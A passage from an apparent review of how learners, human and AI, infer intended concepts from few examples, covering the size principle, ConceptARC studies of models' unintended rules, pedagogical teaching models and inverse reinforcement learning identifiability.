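Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They are all even, but most people would notice that they are also powers of two. There are fifty even numbers up to 100, and six powers of two from 2 to 64. If someone draws examples at random from the concept, each example has a probability of 1/50 under "even numbers" and 1/6 under "powers of two". After $n$ examples that fit both,

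$$\frac{P(\text{powers of two} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{even numbers} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{powers of two})}{P(\text{even numbers})} \times \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^n.$$

The first fraction on the right is the learner's *prior*, its preference before it sees any examples. One example multiplies the odds by about 8, two by 69, three by 579 and four by about 4,800. This is the *size principle*: if the examples are drawn from the concept, each example that a smaller concept contains raises its odds relative to a larger one. This matches common sense, since four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two.

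The prior still matters when there are few examples. Suppose a learner starts by thinking "even numbers" is twenty times as likely as "powers of two". After seeing 16, it still favours "even numbers" by 2.4 to 1. After seeing 16 and 8, it favours "powers of two" by 3.5 to 1.

If two concepts both fit every example, a learner that only checks consistency gives them equal credit, so its preference between them stays at its prior no matter how many examples it sees. This is the right way to reason if the examples weren't drawn from the concept. For instance, if someone picks numbers from 1 to 100 at random and labels each one, the size of the concept has no effect on which numbers come up. A teacher who picks examples to be helpful isn't drawing at random from the concept either.

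The size principle isn't enough on its own, because it always favours the smallest concept that fits, which is the set of the examples and nothing else. The set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 has four members and "powers of two" has six, so four examples favour the smaller set by $(6/4)^4$, or about 5 to 1. A sensible learner also needs a prior that assigns much lower probability to such an arbitrary set.

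### A language model plays the number game

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people with o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. The human answers came from a public dataset with 255 sets of one to four example numbers. At least nine people had judged each possible target from 1 to 100. Bazigaran and Sohn asked o1-mini to answer the same questions with a direct yes or no, and averaged its answers over ten trials.

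Bazigaran and Sohn compared both sets of answers with a Bayesian model of the game. Its possible concepts were rules, such as multiples of five, and intervals, such as 20 to 30. It used the size principle and averaged over concepts instead of picking one. If the concepts that contain a number have a combined probability of 11%, the model gives that number an 11% chance of belonging to the intended concept. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns of answers are identical and can't exceed 1. The average divergence from the Bayesian model was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini.

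People and the language model differed most on sets with a single example. Given only the number 10 or 15, people said yes to some nearby numbers and to some numbers that shared a rule with it, such as other multiples of five. The language model said yes to almost nothing except the example itself. With more examples, its answers came closer to the Bayesian model's, and with four examples they were about as close as people's answers were.

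Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to find out which parts mattered. A lower number means a better match:

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with equal weight on rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model with the weight on rules fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
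| Uses only the concept that makes the examples most likely, with no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last row describes o1-mini best. It fails on single examples as a learner without a prior would. The smallest concept that contains 10 is the interval from 10 to 10, so a learner that looks for the closest fit has no reason to accept any other number.

With the other settings fixed, the Bayesian model matched people slightly better without the size principle. The fitted model includes the principle and matches them better still, but Bazigaran and Sohn don't report a fitted version without it, so these results don't show that people use the principle.

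The evidence that people average over concepts is also weaker than the table suggests. Each human score combines the answers of at least nine people. If each person picked one concept, but different people picked different ones, the combined answers could look as if each person had averaged over several concepts.

The question may partly explain the model's caution, since someone who must answer yes or no after seeing a single number could reasonably refuse to guess. Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, which generalised even less systematically. All of these models were old by the time the study appeared in December 2025, and Bazigaran and Sohn recommend repeating it with newer ones.

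### Rules that fit but were not intended

The number game records only yes-or-no answers, so researchers have to infer the rule from them. Another approach is to ask the learner to state the rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

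Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for both the finished grid and the rule, and compared the rules with those that people had given in an earlier study. They put each rule in one of three classes:

- A *correct-intended* rule fits the demonstrations and uses the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
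- An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

One puzzle produced all three kinds of rule. One person gave the intended rule: "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This happened to fit the demonstrations, so it was correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The rule from o3, to remove all of the smallest objects, was incorrect because it didn't fit every demonstration.

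The table shows the rules that accompanied correct grids. The models received the grids as text and could use Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

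o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% for people. Leaving out people's unclassified rules raises their figure to 9%. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the figure would be 26%, and the gap between people and o3 would almost disappear. That seems unlikely, since many of these rules were unclear or missing, but the size of the gap remains uncertain. The earlier study also kept people's rules only when their grids were correct.

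The puzzles also came in different forms. People saw coloured pictures, while the models read grids of digits in which, say, 1 meant blue and 4 meant yellow. Nobody looking at a picture would think of sorting colours by number. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this.

The models' results with pictures suggest that the digits were only part of the reason for the unintended rules. Among rules that fitted the demonstrations, about 27% were unintended when the models saw pictures, compared with 30% when they saw text. Some of the unintended rules may have come from misreading the pictures, though, because the models were bad at reading them. With pictures, o3 produced a correct grid for only 29.2% of puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so judging it by its grids alone would underestimate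 how often it found that rule.

In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, the older and harder collection that inspired ConceptARC. The model's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%, even though the rules stayed the same. The model may have relied on the order of the digits, or it may just have had more practice reading grids of numbers.

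A stated rule is only limited evidence of how a model found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the models' grids in over 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. But the rules often changed between runs. Across three runs on 48 test grids, the overall share of each model's rules in each class stayed about the same, but a model's rule stayed in the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the grids. The shares therefore describe a tendency across many puzzles and can't predict which rule a model will use on a particular one.

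### Whether a learner sticks to one rule

A learner that has found the intended rule should be able to use it again. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 ideas as the original ConceptARC. Each puzzle had three demonstrations and ten test grids, where the original had three test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the tested models with publicly available weights, solved 63% of the test grids.

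Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread at random over the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of them, so it did solve some puzzles reliably. In many others, it seems to have used a rule that worked on only some grids, or made mistakes applying a good rule. Mondorf and colleagues checked by hand that each puzzle's demonstrations left only one reasonable rule, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

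Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles, and it did far better with more demonstrations. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and for 58% when given 24. The 58% was higher than any language model's score, but the language models were given only three demonstrations per puzzle. The extra demonstrations probably helped by ruling out partial rules and shortcuts that fit the first three.

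Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the demonstrations, to check whether puzzles of the same kind produced similar activity. They compared the activity for each puzzle with the activity for one puzzle that shared a property with it and one that didn't, and counted how often the matching puzzle's activity was closer. Chance would give 50%. In the layer with the clearest pattern, the matching puzzle's activity was closer 73% of the time when the puzzles shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% of the time when they were about the same idea, such as "inside and outside".

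An operation is a good abstraction, so grouping the puzzles by operation isn't a mistake, but it suggests that the model organises them differently from the people who designed them. Mondorf and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, so they can't tell whether the model relies on these groupings to solve the puzzles. There is also no comparable measurement for people, who might group the puzzles by operation too.

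Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and asked each model to use the rule in five ways:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it.
3. Invent a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

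The three named models solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual form. Each of the five models in the study passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training, that share was 1% to 8%. Some of this drop is expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. The study didn't give people the five tests for comparison.

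A rival rule did not explain most of the errors. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for the rule and then gave a wrong answer in another test. On the public puzzles, the program's output matched the model's answer in only 21% of these cases, so the model usually wasn't following its own program. When researchers measure biases, a wrong answer on a distinguishing case may therefore be a slip by a learner that had the right rule. They need many test cases, or a statement of the rule, to tell a preference from a slip.

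The models also had trouble recognising people's mistakes. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong answers that people had produced, but none of those made by deliberately breaking the rule's program. People's errors often come from a slightly different reading of the demonstrations, so they are closer to the intended rule. Averaging over both kinds of wrong answer can therefore overstate how well a learner grasps the concept.

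### Evidence that models learn rules as people do

Other studies have found close matches between people and language models. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026) used an older experiment on made-up adjectives. Participants saw small sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and guessed which ones were "wudsy". They learned the correct answers after each set. There were 112 rules, from "blue" to "the same shape as a yellow object", with about 75 objects for each.

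Loo and colleagues described the same objects in words to several language models. Gemma-7B, a fairly small model from Google, labelled 79.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 77.4% for people. They adjusted Gemma using some of the human answers and tested it on new lists of objects. Its predictions explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, more than the best Bayesian models of the task. Its accuracy also tended to rise and fall at the same points in a list as people's.

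This is strong evidence about behaviour, but the match came partly from the adjustment. All 112 rules had appeared in the training lists, so Loo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 rules left out. The model predicted people's answers on those rules just as well, but the 20 rules were built from the same parts as the others. On two further rules that used the ideas of "majority" and "minority", which appeared in none of the others, the adjusted model did no better than the original.

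Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rules. For rules that need only words like "and", "or" and "not", its final statement was equivalent to the true rule 44% of the time, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. For rules about how an object relates to the others in its set, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent rule. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it gave a list of particular sizes and shapes that explained only 35% of the labels it had seen. Yet its stated rules agreed with its own answers about 96% of the time, so it probably used something like them.

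The original researchers asked participants for their rules, but the answers were too vague to analyse. People could be using the true rules, long lists like GPT-4's, or something else that produces similar answers. The researchers face the same problem as the learner in their experiment, because several rules fit the behaviour they can see.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that training can give networks biases like those of people. Older networks often settled on shallow clues, and many researchers concluded that learning a rule from a few examples required built-in logic. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a network already trained on a great deal of text behaves quite differently from one that starts untrained. They attribute much of this difference to *meta-learning*, in which a network is trained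 on many small learning problems and so gets better at learning new ones.

They also discuss the main objection, which is that a learner that needs far more data than a child presumably doesn't start with a child's biases. Children learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while language models learn from trillions and do much worse when trained on only as many words as a child gets.

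Both points can be true, because they concern different stages of learning. A network may start with the wrong biases and need a vast amount of text to acquire better ones, then learn a new concept from a few examples much as a person would. Someone teaching a concept to a trained model mainly needs to know the model's current biases.

There is some direct evidence that experience shapes people and networks in similar ways. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on the same rule-learning task. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new cases or only recall old ones. They found that people and networks responded to these changes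 in very similar ways.

Cacioli's own experiment is weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion than it seems. Cacioli trained small transformers on sentences in an invented language where, as in children's first nouns, each noun went with a fixed shape while colour and texture varied. The networks could always tell the right shape from a wrong one for nouns they had learned, but for new nouns they chose correctly only 50% to 52% of the time, which is chance. Cacioli concludes that they had memorised the nouns without learning that shape is what matters.

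But both answers to each question about a new noun were shapes, and the networks had never seen the noun. Even a child with a strong shape bias couldn't know whether an unknown noun referred to round or square things. A fairer test would follow the experiments with children by introducing the noun with one object, then offering a choice between something of the same shape and something of the same texture.

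### What a different bias means for learning the intended concept

A learner with an unusual bias can still do what its teacher wanted. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the bottom shape in a stack. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its surrounding rectangle. This rule worked for the demonstrations and would have worked for all of the puzzle's test grids. It would give a wrong answer only for a stack in which another shape filled less of its rectangle than the bottom one did.

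Across many puzzles, though, unintended rules did lead to wrong answers more often. Beger and colleagues' figures imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Harder puzzles may have caused both the unintended rules and the wrong grids, so the choice of rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, rules that fit the same few demonstrations evidently often produce different answers on the next grid.

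A learner doesn't have to resemble people to find the right rule. Loo and colleagues also adjusted a copy of Gemma on the correct labels instead of the human answers. By the last quarter of each list, this copy was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for people, but it explained only 57.6% of the variation in people's answers. If the teacher has a definite rule in mind and can supply enough labels, copying people's mistakes is no advantage. A human-like bias helps more when there are few labels and the teacher expects the learner to infer the rest as another person would.

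Even then, a learner that shares people's biases can learn the wrong concept. People tested on AmbiBench looked for negation without being told to, so a learner with the same bias would be wrong whenever the teacher's intended rule was about the proper noun.

Examples can also overcome a bias towards the wrong rule. Suppose a learner starts out favouring the wrong rule by 1,000 to 1 and assumes that one label in ten is a mistake. Each example that fits only the right rule multiplies the odds for that rule by 0.9/0.1, or 9. After four such examples, the learner favours the right rule by about 6.6 to 1.

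Real models may update less readily than this. Si and colleagues gave the instruction-trained GPT-3 examples in which punctuation predicted the label and sentiment didn't, and the model kept labelling by sentiment. A measured bias is also specific to the rules tested. If a model prefers sentiment to punctuation, we can infer little about whether it would prefer the truth to what a labeller believes. Si and colleagues found that the same model could have a strong preference on one task and none on another.

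## Deciding whether the examples were chosen to teach

The size principle applies when examples are drawn at random from the concept, but a teacher picks examples deliberately. Suppose someone wants to convey "even numbers" with three examples. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) points out that 2, 2, 2 is as likely as 2, 18, 202 if the person draws numbers at random from a list and can repeat them. But no sensible teacher would show 2, 2, 2, because the learner would probably conclude that the concept was just 2.

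A learner who knows that someone is teaching can ask why the teacher chose this example instead of another. People often do this in conversation. If a rail company announces that some trains are running, passengers conclude that others aren't. The announcement would still be true if every train were running, but then the company would have said so.

### The teaching equations

Shafto and Goodman turned this reasoning into a model in 2008, and Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, developed and tested it. Let $h$ be a concept and $d$ the examples. The teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to believe in the right concept:

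$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

The learner works backwards from the teacher's choice:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how carefully the teacher chooses. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the concept, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher comes to pick only the most helpful ones.

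Suppose concept 1 contains only $x$, concept 2 contains $x$ and $y$, and the learner starts with no preference. The teacher shows $x$. A learner that only checks consistency gives concept 1 a probability of 0.5, since $x$ fits both. It would have been certain of concept 2 after seeing $y$. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ who wants to convey concept 2 to this learner therefore chooses $x$ and $y$ in the ratio 0.5 to 1, and so shows $x$ a third of the time. A teacher of concept 1 can only show $x$. A learner that takes this into account gives concept 1 a probability of

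$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/3} = 0.75.$$

| What the learner assumes | Chance of seeing $x$ under concept 1 | Chance of seeing $x$ under concept 2 | Probability of concept 1 after $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone labelled an object picked at random | Same as for concept 2 | Same as for concept 1 | 0.5 |
| Someone drew at random from the concept | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| A teacher chose, with $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
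| A teacher chose, with $\alpha = 4$ | 1 | 1/17 | 0.94 |

A teacher who expects the learner to have reached 0.75 has even more reason to show $y$ for concept 2, so the learner's probability for concept 1 after $x$ rises to 0.83, then 0.875, and approaches 1 as the rounds of reasoning continue. In the limit, $x$ can only mean concept 1. Shafto and colleagues use this limit as their prediction, though they don't suppose that people go through every round in their heads.

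The two equations have other solutions. For example, a teacher and learner could agree that $y$ stands for concept 1, even though $y$ isn't in it, and still understand each other perfectly. Shafto and colleagues exclude such codes by starting from a teacher who picks at random among examples that fit the concept.

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network and a student network together to communicate rectangles using two points. The student found the right rectangle, but the points had no clear relation to it. When they first trained the student on random points from inside each rectangle and then trained the teacher, the teacher learned to show points near opposite corners. So two machines can become good at teaching each other in a way that doesn't help them understand a human teacher.

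### How people choose examples

People also choose corners when they teach. In one of Shafto and colleagues' experiments, 18 students taught rectangles by marking points inside or outside them. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. Other students had to guess the rectangle from two inside points. They tended to draw it with the points near its corners when they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had picked the points themselves.

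In a second experiment, 84 people saw three example lines and judged which new lines belonged to the same concept, a range of line lengths. Some saw lines that a teacher had selected and others saw random draws. Independently of this, the researchers told some people that a teacher had selected the examples and told the rest that the selection was random.

People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines generalised more narrowly. The narrowest judgements came from people who held this belief about lines that were actually random. This makes sense because a helpful teacher would include a short line and a long one to mark the limits, so three lines of middling length would suggest a small range. But no teacher had chosen the lines this group saw, so their inference rested on a false assumption.

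In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) studied more complicated concepts. They asked 39 online workers to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", using as many examples as they liked. The workers gave between 1 and 13 examples and labelled 6.6% of them wrongly.

The workers often gave a string that fitted the rule and then changed it slightly so that it didn't. Someone teaching "exactly five digits" might follow 12345 with 1234 and 1234A. The first change rules out "any number of digits" and the second rules out "any five characters". More correct examples might not have ruled out these alternatives. Ouyang and Frank confirmed the pattern by grouping strings that differed by only a couple of edits. Each set of examples formed 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 if the strings had been shuffled between sets. The groups also tended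 to start with a string that fitted the rule.

They then showed each set to ten people, who often guessed the rule. But some learners thought the five digits had to be in increasing order. A teacher probably thinks of the string 12345 first, and it happens to fit an extra rule the teacher never considered.

Ouyang and Frank also gave the examples to two computer learners, one of which assumed a teacher. Each had to choose between the correct rule and two similar ones. The learner that assumed a teacher usually did better, in one case giving the correct rule a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.25. It gained nothing when it assumed $\alpha = 1$, perhaps because the workers chose examples more carefully than that value implies. This is a small demonstration, since there were only three rules and the learner's list of possible example sets came from real teachers. Ouyang and Frank suspect that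 mislabelled examples could be especially harmful to a learner that assumes a teacher.

### Showing a task and doing it

People can also choose a demonstration in order to teach. Someone who washes their hands conspicuously after handling raw chicken may want an observer to learn that the step matters. Ho and colleagues adapted the teaching equations to this case. In their model, the teacher prefers a path that would convey the right reward to an observer who assumes the teacher is Boltzmann-rational and simply doing the task.

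In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route made the destination clearer from the start because it led away from the other goals. People who were showing a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who weren't. The people showing a partner did this even though reaching the goal by any route would have revealed it.

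The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible rewards. All 58 people knew which colours were safe, and half of them also knew that someone would watch their path and then have to cross a different grid. Those who didn't expect to be watched took efficient routes. Those who did visited more of the safe colours, and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a previously visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups earned about the same number of points.

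Because of these detours, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred weights closer to the true ones from the showing paths, even though it assumed that everyone was just doing the task. So a learner can benefit from examples chosen to teach even if it doesn't account for how they were chosen.

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) tested how much it helps observers to know that someone is trying to teach them. They played the 464 recorded paths to new people, who judged which colours were safe, and told some of them that the person on the screen was trying to show them the answer. In the statistical model reported in the fuller account, *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), watching someone who was trying to show the answer multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while being told that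 the person was doing so multiplied them by only 1.14. An observer who would otherwise get 80% of the colours right would get about 86% with the first effect alone and about 82% with the second alone.

Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from better reasoning about the teacher. The researchers found no clear sign that the instruction helped more when it was true than when it was false. It may have made some observers pay closer attention. It also raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale.

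### When the person was not teaching

A learner that wrongly assumes its examples were chosen to teach will read too much into them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether this error is worse than failing to notice when a person really is teaching. In their terms, a *literal* person simply pursues their own reward, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will inform the robot. A robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes.

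In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses either one equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot sees someone on the pavement. With equal priors, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3, and a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, gives it 0. This is the earlier case, with the pavement as $x$ and the grass as $y$. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot has ruled out something that will be true a third of the time, whereas if the person was pedagogic, the literal robot is merely less certain than it could be.

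Milli and Dragan prove a general version. Let $U(H, R)$ be the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. Write $H_0$ and $R_0$ for the literal person and robot, and $H_1$ and $R_1$ for the pedagogic ones. Then

$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does. A pedagogic robot with a literal person is therefore the worst of the four pairings.

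This gives the literal robot the better worst case, but it doesn't make it the better choice on average. If the person is pedagogic with probability $p$, the pedagogic robot does better overall when

$$p\,[U(H_1,R_1) - U(H_1,R_0)] > (1-p)\,[U(H_0,R_0) - U(H_0,R_1)].$$

Neither bracket can be negative, but the theorem doesn't determine which is larger. A robot that works with professional instructors might reasonably assume that its examples were chosen to teach, but one that watches people in a kitchen probably shouldn't.

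The evidence from real people favours the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. When Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better, as expected, with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. It evidently lost this advantage with real teachers because they don't behave like the model.

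The pedagogic robot did worse than the literal robot with real people partly because some of them weren't teaching much. The pedagogic model was the better description for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which the other 30% acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still ahead in that simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

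Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan explain that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring rewards. In their example, two rewards sometimes lead to the same demonstration. An accurate model predicts that demonstration equally often under both, so the robot learns nothing from it. A less accurate model overstates how often it occurs under reward B, so the robot favours B, which is the correct reward in two cases out of three.

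The example depends on a second mistake. The robot assumes that the two rewards are equally common, but B is twice as common in the data, and the worse model happens to compensate for this error. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also favor B. So the example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with the real demonstrations.

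### Instructions and descriptions

A learner can try to infer what the person had in mind instead of committing to one assumption. Language makes this easier because the form of a sentence is a clue. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways for a guide to advise a mushroom picker. An *instruction* names an action, such as "take the spotted red one". A *description* gives the value of a feature, such as "spots are worth +1".

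Which is more useful depends on how many patches of mushrooms the picker will visit before getting more advice. Sumers and colleagues call this number the *horizon*, $H$. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones, so the value of a piece of advice is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}.$$

Suppose an instruction earns 2 in the present patch and an average of 0.2 in each later one, where the same mushroom may not grow. A description earns 1.5 in the present patch and 1 in each later one. With only one patch, the instruction earns more (2 against 1.5). With two patches, the description earns more per patch on average (1.25 against 1.1), and with four its lead is larger (1.13 against 0.65).

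A listener can reverse this calculation. If the guide gave an instruction, they were probably thinking of the patch in front of them, and the listener shouldn't conclude much about mushrooms in general. A description suggests that the guide was thinking further ahead. The listener considers each possible horizon along with each possible set of feature values $w$, and adds up the results:

$$P(w \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H P_{\text{guide}}(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w),$$

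where $s$ is the visible patch and $u$ is the advice.

Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 imaginary tourists by choosing from menus of instructions and descriptions. Each tourist was visiting one, two or four patches. Nearly everyone used both kinds of advice, and people mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more. The researchers gave the advice to several artificial listeners. They measured the average reward the advice would earn in future patches, and the regret over 25 choices if the listener also learned from experience.

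| Listener | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | Not measured | 12.14 |
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the guide considered one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the guide considered four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers how many patches the guide considered | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows how many patches the tourist will visit | 0.93 | 9.42 |

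The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more future reward than the one given the tourist's itinerary. People apparently didn't always plan for the number of patches the researchers gave them, so the true itinerary didn't quite match the horizon they had in mind. The listener given the itinerary still had lower regret.

All the listeners that reasoned about the guide did better than the literal one here, even with a fixed assumption about the horizon. The averages include many guides who really were planning ahead, which may be why this result looks more favourable than Milli and Dragan's. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) also simulated guides who all considered only one patch. A listener that assumed a longer horizon then did worse than a literal listener, but one that inferred the horizon did not.

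The method probably works because the two kinds of advice are so easy to tell apart. A path across coloured tiles gives a much weaker clue about whether someone is teaching. The menus also guaranteed that the listener understood every word, which ordinary speech doesn't. People departed from the model in at least one respect, often preferring the true statement even when it earned less. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate if that led to better choices, for example by saying spots were worth +2 instead of +1.

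### Language models as teachers and learners

Recent language models seem to take a learner's knowledge into account when they choose examples. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed models the route that an imaginary learner had taken through a network of points with rewards. The model could reveal one connection to help the learner find a better route. Most models' choices were best described as those of an ideal teacher, who infers from the route which connections the learner doesn't know about, rather than those of a teacher who just points to a large reward. Prompting the models to consider what the learner knew didn't reliably improve their later teaching, and sometimes made it worse.

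It is less clear whether models interpret examples as chosen by a teacher. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of people and models, includes a version of the number game in which an unknown program produced 15, 39 and 35. Only two of the 11 people who answered thought 41 was a likely next number. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted 41 in all ten of their runs, because all the numbers so far were odd.

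The people had some reason for their judgment. If the program drew at random from the odd numbers up to 100, all three would be below 40 only about 6% of the time, and a teacher trying to convey "odd numbers" would have good reason to spread them out. But *CogGym* presents this trial as an illustration, selected because people and models disagreed so much, and nobody told either group that a teacher had chosen the numbers.

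There seems to be no published test of whether a language model draws different conclusions from the same examples when it is told that someone chose them to teach. Shafto and colleagues' experiment with lines would be easy to adapt, since only the story that comes with the examples would need to change. The adapted experiment would show whether a model makes the same mistake as the people who saw random lines and believed a teacher had chosen them.

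## Collecting evidence that separates the candidates

A learner with several candidates left can look for more evidence, but only a case on which they disagree will help. One photograph of a tank in the sun could have exposed the problem to the Army researchers, but another hundred photographs of tanks under cloud would not have helped. Such cases may be rare or hard to recognise, and somebody has to supply the right answer for them.

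One option is for the person to repeat the task in a different place. Other options need a reward that is correct in unusual cases, the person's time to answer questions, or a machine that understands what the person says.

### Demonstrating the task in a second environment

Demonstrations from a single environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that a second set of demonstrations of the same reward can distinguish them if it comes from a sufficiently different environment, and sometimes if it comes from someone with a different discount factor. The learner then knows the reward up to a constant added to every step, which doesn't affect behaviour in their setting.

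They assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator who gives the bonus for unpredictability a weight of $\lambda$. In a single environment, every reward that fits the demonstrations has the form

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

The demonstrations reveal the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, but $v(s)$, the value of being in each state, could be anything. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 rewards to find. The two probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the learner observes only ten independent numbers and ten values remain free. A second environment provides another ten numbers about the same 20 rewards. This can be just enough to determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which no behaviour could reveal.

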